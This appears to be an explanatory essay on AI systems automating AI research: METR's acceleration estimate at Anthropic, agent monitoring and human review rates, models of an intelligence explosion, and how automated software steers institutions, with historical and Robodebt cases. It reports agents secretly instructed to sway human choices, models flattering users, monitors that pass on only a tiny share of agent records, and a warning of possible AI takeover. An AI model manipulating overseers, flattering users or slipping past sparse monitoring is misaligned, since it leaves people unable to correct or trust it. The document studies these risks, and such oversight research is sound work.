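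Agents also still need a lot of human help. In the six months before OpenAI published these figures in September 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

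Google DeepMind's statements about AlphaEvolve describe particular improvements and give little idea of how much AI speeds up its research overall. An outside assessment, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that the speed-up is much lower there than at rival companies, because Google DeepMind's models were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents. It adds that this guess could be wrong if Google DeepMind's staff mostly use Anthropic's models.

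### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Lines of code, survey answers and agent-days describe the effort that goes into making models. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon tests, tried to measure the output, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

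Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and how much Anthropic spent running agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. The research group Epoch AI publishes the original index for models from many companies. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

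The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things, so METR also gave a broader judgement. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, for instance if recent automation of research has effects that the scores don't yet show.

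Part of the acceleration was hidden from anyone who followed only the public models, so progress looked steadier to them than it was. Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

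AI progress can speed up without help from AI, for instance because of a new training method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, measured by the best score on the public index. Coding agents could hardly have caused it, and Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length.

METR had to separate AI's contribution to the recent acceleration from those of human research and computing power. METR had explained in a July 2026 note that such estimates always lag behind events, because the effects appear only once a finished model has the new abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks that other causes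 probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic's progress would have sped up to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

METR also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions have mattered much less so far, though there are signs that they will soon matter more. A large acceleration therefore required neither a model that could do research alone nor a very large number of perfect assistants. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, employees who used the company's most capable model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's speedup can't be taken as the company's.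 An engineer who writes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's full report was about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation that the details are commercially valuable and could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material, and it said they did.

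There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also disclosed that its own staff disagreed about some of the findings, and it was willing to contradict Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, whereas people usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating. The estimate of roughly double is the best available for any laboratory, but readers have to accept METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

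### Work, review and decisions

The speed of a company's research is a separate question from who controls it. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean a company giving its AI research to agents, and they distinguish the handoff of work, review and decisions. By their account, companies have almost finished handing over the work, are rapidly handing over the review, and still make most decisions themselves.

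Agents do the reviewing because people can't read fast enough. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitoring program checks every action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before an agent can carry it out, and blocks about one in 47,000. A second monitor checks records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that there are 50 to 100 million records a week, because the monitor flags one or two in every thousand. People therefore read at most about one in a million.

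This could be adequate if the monitors reliably passed on the right 50. Companies have tested the monitors by planting faults, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. They propose planting faults across all the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. In the United States, the authorities already test airport security staff this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their screens.

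Some decisions set the direction of research, such as which questions to study and which experiments to run. Others authorise something costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run, the release of a model or a reduction in monitoring. Agents already make many small decisions about direction, as they did in the supervision project, but companies still reserve the important authorisations for senior people.

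Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index in September 2026 that rates AI's part in the company's research tasks on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5 nobody is involved. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

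Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions such as safety assessments. The definition of level 4 doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a person still makes the request and approves the result. Somebody could ask Claude to make training code faster, let it work for a day and then accept the new version. Claude would have led that task without making any decision that mattered to the company. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, but it is mainly a handover of work and the small decisions it involves.

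Pistillo and colleagues' better argument is that a person can approve something without having decided it. They cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. If agents prepare the choices, write the summaries and recommend an answer, the person who signs may add very little. They suggest giving senior staff some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the staff reject.

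Companies also have a reason to hand more work to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the sessions would finish five times as fast. As agents do more of the work, each remaining human step holds up more of it, so a company that keeps its human checks loses more time to them every year, while its competitors may be dropping theirs.

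### A threshold or a scale

The path from ordinary software tools to full recursive self-improvement is mostly gradual. Models can take over each job in AI research a little at a time, and they have taken over different jobs at very different rates. Progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled while people were still directing the research. AI development has therefore already met Axios' condition for the singularity, that machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It has not met the condition in *When AI builds itself*, which requires a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously.

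The far end of the scale is a real boundary, because either people take part or they don't. But for Pistillo and colleagues, agents reach it only when they have both the ability to do all the work, review and decisions without people, and the authority to do so. Ability will probably arrive one job at a time, as it has so far. Authority can change in an afternoon, if a company decides that agents may start large training runs without a signature. A cautious company might keep the signature for years after its agents could do without it, and a reckless one might drop it too early. (Whether progress would run away after that depends on other things, such as how much computing power the experiments need.)

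The boundary can also vary within a company. Suppose a laboratory has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If the 26 are spread evenly, people lead most of the work in every line. But AI could instead lead every task in two lines and six tasks in a third. Agents in those two lines might then improve training code or data from start to finish, with people only supervising, while the company's published figure would still be 26%.

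## Whether self-improvement would stay gradual

AI can make research much faster without setting off an intelligence explosion. While people still do part of the work, their part limits the total speed-up. Once AI does all of it, the outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Researchers have only rough estimates of this balance, and no company has yet automated all of its research.

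### While people still do part of the work

Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of a research project by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* years, so the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, a one-year project takes 0.28 years, or about 3.6 times the old speed. As with software releases, the work left to people limits the speedup, in this case to five times. A company in this position would progress faster than before, but at a steady pace. To go beyond five times, it would have to hand over more of the work to AI.

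Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the actual speed-up at Anthropic from its report that contributors were merging eight times as much code as before. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding (*s* = 0.5). The formula cannot produce Anthropic's figure under that assumption, because it treats every project as a fixed mix of tasks. Even if coding were instant, people would finish at most twice as many projects and write twice as much code. If the figure means what it seems to, the mix must have changed. For example, a researcher might now test ten ideas in code instead of spending a week deciding which one to test.

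Kwa therefore used a formula in which code can partly replace other work, and output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 (√8) times the output. The result changes little if code is a somewhat better or worse replacement than the formula assumes, provided people divide their time sensibly.

The estimate changes more if the new lines are worth less than the old ones. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code grew by a factor of only about 4.4, and researchers' output by a factor of about 2.1. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

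Research also needs computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under which making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

### When AI does all the work

A standard economic model of research can describe full automation. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R*^λ · *A*^(−β). The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

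*R* grows only as fast as companies can hire when people do the research. If AI does it instead, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, this growth rate rises if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1 and falls if *r* is less than 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

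The following cases all start with a doubling that takes six months:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) | λ = β (*r* = 1) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 (*r* = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.9 months | 6 months | 8.2 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Total for the first ten | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |

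When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the model reaches infinity after about 7.5 years. The model must fail before then, because nothing real becomes infinite, but it could still describe much of the growth up to that point. The first thousandfold improvement takes 3.7 years, the second less than two years, and the third 11 months. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, so progress slows even though no one is holding it back.

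The two paths look much alike at first. After two years, the software is about 23 times better in the explosive case and 11 times better in the fading one. Current measurements are too inconsistent to tell the two paths apart by how much the software has improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates that cover every stage of AI software development, one of 3.5 times a year and the other of 10, which compound to about 12 times and 100 times over two years.

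The model also doesn't determine how fast progress would be on the first day of full automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model needs about half a million to do a day of research. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Unless AI had already been doing most of the work, research effort could jump at the start, whatever the value of *r*.

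### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three fields of AI research. Their central values of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about a year and a half.

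The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. The 90% interval for one field runs from about 0.4 to 2.7, and only one of the three intervals lies entirely above 1. The average λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Progress speeds up if *r*, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between them. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* would still be 1.4, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and the mathematical limit would be almost three years away instead of about 19 months.

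Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true value of *r* could be lower or higher than estimated. Software and computing power grew together in the past, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better scaffolds, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way. Economists have tested models of this kind on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well they work at much higher rates.

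### Is the loop strong enough today?

The feedback can sustain an acceleration before companies fully automate research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort each gain in AI capability adds, and whether that effort then produces an even faster gain. They roughly calculate that the loop would sustain itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

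They compare this threshold with what has happened since Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's models have gained 16 points since then, and its staff estimate that they have become about four times as productive. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start, that is an average gain of 9% per point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, however. Using Kwa's estimate of 1.7 times for research as a whole, each point adds only about 3%, a fifth of what the loop needs.

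The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability brings a smaller gain in research speed, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. That reason no longer holds, because METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but his other reasons remain. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but still find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

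But an average over 16 points may hide a recent change. According to Kwa's analysis, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. If research productivity followed a similar pattern, the latest points were worth far more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to grow as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the authors say in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate is plausible for the recent past but weak evidence about 2028.

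### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there was ever enough evidence to expect an intelligence explosion. Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives computer chips as the main example of ideas becoming harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each researcher achieved only an eighteenth as much as in 1971.

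This is good evidence that β is greater than 0, but it doesn't show that *r* is less than 1. When a technology grows steadily, *r* equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of the research effort. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in this period, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so *r* was roughly 5. Progress would have sped up if better chips had automatically supplied the researchers for the next generation, but they didn't, and each new generation also needed more expensive factories. Genewein and colleagues note that artificial researchers would be easier to add than human ones. At the current growth of effective computing power, a company could run 18 times as many of them for the same money after little more than a year.

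Thorstad also argues that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear improvements in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic in a player's odds of winning, so a program that gains the same number of points every year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

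The objection still matters for one step in the growth model, the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the software. This assumption is reasonable when better software lets a company run more copies, but much less certain when it makes each copy smarter. If effort grew only with the square root of *A*, the effective *r* would halve, and the explosive case in the table (*r* = 1.2) would become a fading one (*r* = 0.6).

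Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more intelligent than the average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design hardly anything of the kind. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the claim holds at one level of intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion needs it to hold at every higher level too. He is right, and forecasts that progress will fade have the same problem, because a value of *r* below 1 today might not stay below 1.

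### Chips, experiments and data

The growth model treats research as thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of artificial researchers doubles and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run half as many experiments.

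Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Software alone might cause one if researchers could learn what they need from small experiments, as they already do for some questions. But some discoveries, such as the transformer, bring big gains to models trained with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains to models trained with little. Better algorithms could therefore accumulate faster than companies can build the data centres to exploit them, and the pace of construction would then limit how fast capability grows.

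More computing power requires money and political consent as well as engineering. AI companies can spend their growing revenue on chips. This creates a slower feedback loop outside the laboratory, which could keep progress going even if *r* is below 1. But Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

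A lack of data is a much bigger problem for some abilities than for others. After 2028, the internet is on course to supply less new text than developers need, even at the present rate of progress. Models can generate some of the missing data themselves for tasks that a computer can check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can practise in simulated environments billions of times, but says that learning from a few examples as efficiently as people do will probably take new methods.

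Genewein and colleagues doubt that a current model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts that came in between. If new concepts have to come from observing the world, then how fast chemicals react and organisms grow will limit how fast AI can improve. The researchers also worry about evaluation, because people would need tests that work for systems more capable than themselves. A self-improvement loop that rewards the wrong thing might stall or make its models worse.

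AI may speed up some parts of its own development and leave others behind. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55% of what it was. Making that process a thousand times cheaper would still leave the total just over 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts left behind limit it. They also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate soon on tasks whose results can be checked than on all tasks. Mathematics and software could then change explosively while hospitals and schools changed gradually.

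Using more agents may also bring diminishing returns. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more they repeat one another's work, and it predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In the growth model, this repetition means a small λ. With λ = 0.3, doubling the number of agents would make progress only 23% faster.

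### How long one round takes

The growth model also assumes that every improvement immediately starts helping with the next. But a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before using it for research, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time.

No process can reach infinity in a finite number of rounds. The curve could become vertical only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, which Ord thinks very unlikely. Growth can still be faster than exponential without such shrinking. Suppose the level starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current level. The level then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806 in three rounds, which take nine months if each round lasts three months.

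Ord considers it plausible that progress will start out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate explosively as AI shortens each round of self-improvement, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Growth in the faster exponential phase would be steady, but it may be too fast for anyone outside the laboratory to follow. Even if AI only multiplied the present pace by ten, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what now takes a decade.

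A minimum generation time would also make AI improve in fewer, larger steps. If the software could double in quality every month but each new model took three months to train, each model would be about eight times better than the last.

### Patel and Erdil

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

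Patel's main reason is how quickly AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous problems. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is good at, because great persistence and skill can find many easy improvements that people have missed. Erdil's earlier work suggests a reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 article he wrote with two co-authors among those arguing that a shortage of good data could hold AI back.

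The comparison with mathematics is partly convincing. AI research has many clear scores that an agent can try to improve, and AI has already improved some of them far beyond what people managed. But a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre, whereas testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks of computing. The comparison therefore supports rapid gains in efficiency and code more than Patel's date for expert-level AI in every field.

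The two forecasts are less opposed than their dates suggest, since a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years is high. Paul Christiano, who proposed the test for a slow takeoff, has become more alarmed than either forecaster. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that he expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. It also warns that small changes in the estimated acceleration can shift the predicted dates a lot, so part of the disagreement may come from small differences in how people interpret the same few measurements.

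### Telling the two paths apart

On either path, progress would speed up as AI took over more of the work. When AI's share rises from 50% to 90%, research gets faster even if *r* is 0.8. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with both paths. The difference would appear once AI did nearly all the work and its share could hardly rise further. If each doubling of the software still took less time than the one before, without faster growth in chips, the loop would be driving the acceleration. If the doublings stopped getting shorter, automation would have made progress faster without causing an explosion.

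Some evidence could come earlier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives conditions for an explosion from how fast companies are automating research, which the companies can already observe. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both. If extra researchers alone would add almost nothing, chips are the bottleneck and progress will probably follow the chip supply. If chip growth slowed and software progress slowed by as much, the historical estimates of *r* would be too high.

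Ord recommends that companies report their generation times. A steady fall from months to weeks would make an explosion more likely, while training runs that kept taking three months would limit how often gains could build on one another. Knowing where the gains occur would also help, because an acceleration confined to tasks that a computer can check may be only temporary. Ord cautions that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, since the pattern may change later.

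The time available for measuring also depends on how explosive the process is. With *r* = 1.2, as in the table, the first four doublings take 22 months, compared with 24 if growth were exponential. Present measurements could easily miss this difference, but the mathematical limit would still be more than five years away. With Chan and colleagues' average values, the first four doublings take about 12.5 months instead of 18. That difference would be much easier to notice, but by then the limit would be only about six months away.

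## Automated systems that steer institutions

However fast AI improves, governments and companies still choose which decisions to give to machines. But they can lose practical control of a decision they have kept if the official who signs it depends on software to find the evidence and write the draft. Such software steers the institution by determining what officials see, which cases come first, what the drafts contain or which options are available. It can do this without formal authority or goals of its own.

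### Four roles

Suppose a city office is handling an application for housing benefit. Software could play any of four roles:

| Role | What the software produces | What the official does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing | A summary of the applicant's file | Weighs the facts and decides |
| Recommending | Advice to refuse the application | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| Drafting | A finished letter of refusal | Signs, edits or rewrites it |
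| Deciding | The refusal itself | Nothing, unless the applicant appeals |

The official does less in each row than in the one above it, but the software can steer the outcome from any of them.

An automated system can steer an institution's decisions by selecting the evidence that officials see. Many AI systems answer questions about a file by first retrieving a few relevant pages. The software turns the question and every page into lists of numbers, measures how close each page is to the question, and passes only the closest pages to a language model. If an applicant's file has 300 pages and the model receives 10, the official reads a summary of those 10. The summary might omit a doctor's letter explaining why the applicant missed a deadline because the model never received it, and the official would not know the letter existed.

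The order of cases matters when an office cannot deal with all of them. If inspectors have time for 100 of 1,000 suspicious applications, the program that ranks the applications determines which 900 nobody inspects. Defaults also matter because they make one answer easier than another. When the draft decision is a refusal, an official can simply sign it, but to approve the application they have to write a new letter and perhaps explain the change to a supervisor.

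Whoever defines the score that a system is built to optimize can also steer its results. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) of an algorithm that many American health providers used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The algorithm used predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients too low a priority. The problem went largely unnoticed until outside researchers examined the algorithm.

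Software that only informs officials can steer an institution more effectively than software that makes decisions. An applicant refused by a program under published rules knows about the refusal and can appeal, but if a program leaves an applicant's letter out of the summary an official reads, neither of them knows there is anything to challenge.

### What a clerk can check

Suppose a clerk works 400 minutes a day. Reading and approving a draft takes 2 minutes, so the clerk can approve 200 drafts a day. Reconstructing a case from the original documents, without using the draft, takes 40 minutes, so the clerk can reconstruct only 10. The office would need 20 clerks to reconstruct all 200.

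The clerk could reconstruct some cases and approve the rest, but each reconstruction takes as long as 20 approvals. Suppose the clerk reconstructs one randomly chosen case a day and approves 180 others. If 2% of drafts contain a serious mistake that a quick reading doesn't reveal, the clerk will find one about every 50 working days. By then, about 180 wrong decisions will have gone out with the clerk's signature.

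The *verification gap* is the difference between what an overseer formally approves and what they can check. Here the clerk approves 200 cases but could check only 10. The gap widens whenever drafting gets faster and checking doesn't, as has happened inside AI companies, where people read only a tiny share of their agents' work.

This kind of change can be very gradual. A clerk might reconstruct ten cases a day in January, five in June and one in December, as the queue grows and the software's drafts improve. The clerk would keep the same job title and legal powers all year, and no record would show a date on which the software took over.

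### Three cases from imperial China

Niu argues that rulers faced this problem long before computers existed. He distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information and govern. A Chinese emperor had the right to decide everything but could not read every report from a huge territory. He depended on ministers, secretaries and messengers, who could gain governing power without claiming the throne. Niu calls this the Chancellor Trap and illustrates it with three dynasties.

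Near the end of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who had called it a deer prosecuted. The officials all knew what the animal was, but they were now terrified of contradicting the chancellor, so the emperor could no longer rely on what anyone told him.

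Niu compares this with training language models on human ratings. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, and experiments have found models endorsing users' mistaken opinions. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao frightened other people into lying to the emperor, whereas a flattering model falsely reassures the user directly. But a minister who asks such a model about a favourite policy may be as badly informed as the emperor was.

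The Tang case concerns the order in which information arrives. After the An Lushan Rebellion, the emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others. This let them influence decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign came too late to affect his decision. Software that retrieves and ranks documents can similarly affect what a modern official reads in time.

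In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in his own hands, which left him with far more paperwork than one person could handle. The court came to rely on a Grand Secretariat, whose members attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the reply, in red ink, but according to the dynasty's official history he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US court case in which a lawyer submitted a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked professional, and checking every citation would have taken much longer than accepting it.

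Niu chose these cases because they illustrate so well how an intermediary can gain power over a ruler, so they aren't evidence of how often it happens. Rulers have also found ways around their intermediaries. Under the later Qing dynasty, officials could bypass the secretaries by sending secret reports straight to the emperor.

### More digital states, fewer recorded failures

Niu also looked for evidence in ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu took the record of failures from the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents from press reports and other public sources, and measured digitalisation by the previous year's score on a United Nations index of how extensively governments provide services online. The analysis compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as their legal systems, could not produce the result.

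As governments put more services online, their countries became less likely to have any recorded AI failure in a given year. An increase of 0.1 in the index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with ten countries. A second calculation, limited to the six countries that had recorded failures in some years but not others, also found a negative association.

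Niu found no clear relationship between online services and the number of incidents per million people. Niu interprets this as a sign that digitalisation affects whether failures become visible, but not how many there are once they do. However, the calculation used all 80 yearly observations, including those without incidents, so it doesn't isolate the visible failures.

The data have other problems. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so there are about four readings for each country. The incident database also includes failures by private companies, and a government's online tax forms have no obvious influence on whether a newspaper reports that a self-driving car hit a cyclist. Niu fairly describes the exercise as a plausibility probe.

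Even a much stronger correlation would fit two competing explanations. More capable administrations may prevent failures, or they may settle complaints and correct errors internally so that fewer reach the press. The number of recorded failures equals actual failures multiplied by the share that become public. A country with 100 failures, of which 5% become public, has 5 on record, and so does a country with 20 failures, of which 25% become public. Niu calls this *observational equivalence* and acknowledges that the paper's data cannot separate the two explanations.

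A count of errors that does not depend on press reports could show whether few errors are reported because few occur. A clerk could reconstruct 500 randomly chosen closed cases in 50 working days, at 10 a day. If errors were rare in that sample too, good administration would explain why the press had reported so few.

### Making drafts easier to check

Niu proposes four safeguards, and the most practical is a log of what the software left out. For each important decision, the system would list the documents it found but excluded, with a standard reason for each. Reviewers could then notice, for example, that the system routinely dropped rulings in favour of applicants. If such a log cut the time to reconstruct a case from 40 minutes to 10, the clerk could check 40 cases a day instead of 10.

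Niu would also slow down high-stakes approvals by requiring officials to look at the evidence or write down their reasons before they sign. If each approval took 10 minutes instead of 2, the office would need five clerks to deal with 200 cases. Niu expects few organisations to accept such delays voluntarily, and so looks to regulation and government purchasing rules. The other two safeguards are a safety team that can block a release and is independent of the team that improves the system's scores, and a review in which every important draft comes with a written counter-argument.

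### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system came close to making decisions itself. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight. The government took their annual earnings from tax records, averaged them over the year and compared the averages with the fortnightly reports, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

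Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have concealed $13,000 while on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer for steady earnings, but people on benefits often have irregular ones.

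The person then had to show that the debt was wrong. Niu considers this burden of proof central to the harm, since it made notices very hard to challenge and kept complaints from alerting ministers. The scheme lasted from 2015–16 until 2019, even though oversight agencies had investigated it and tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled the debts based on averaging, and apologised. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), from Australia's financial regulator APRA, adds that the scheme broke the legal rules for calculating income.

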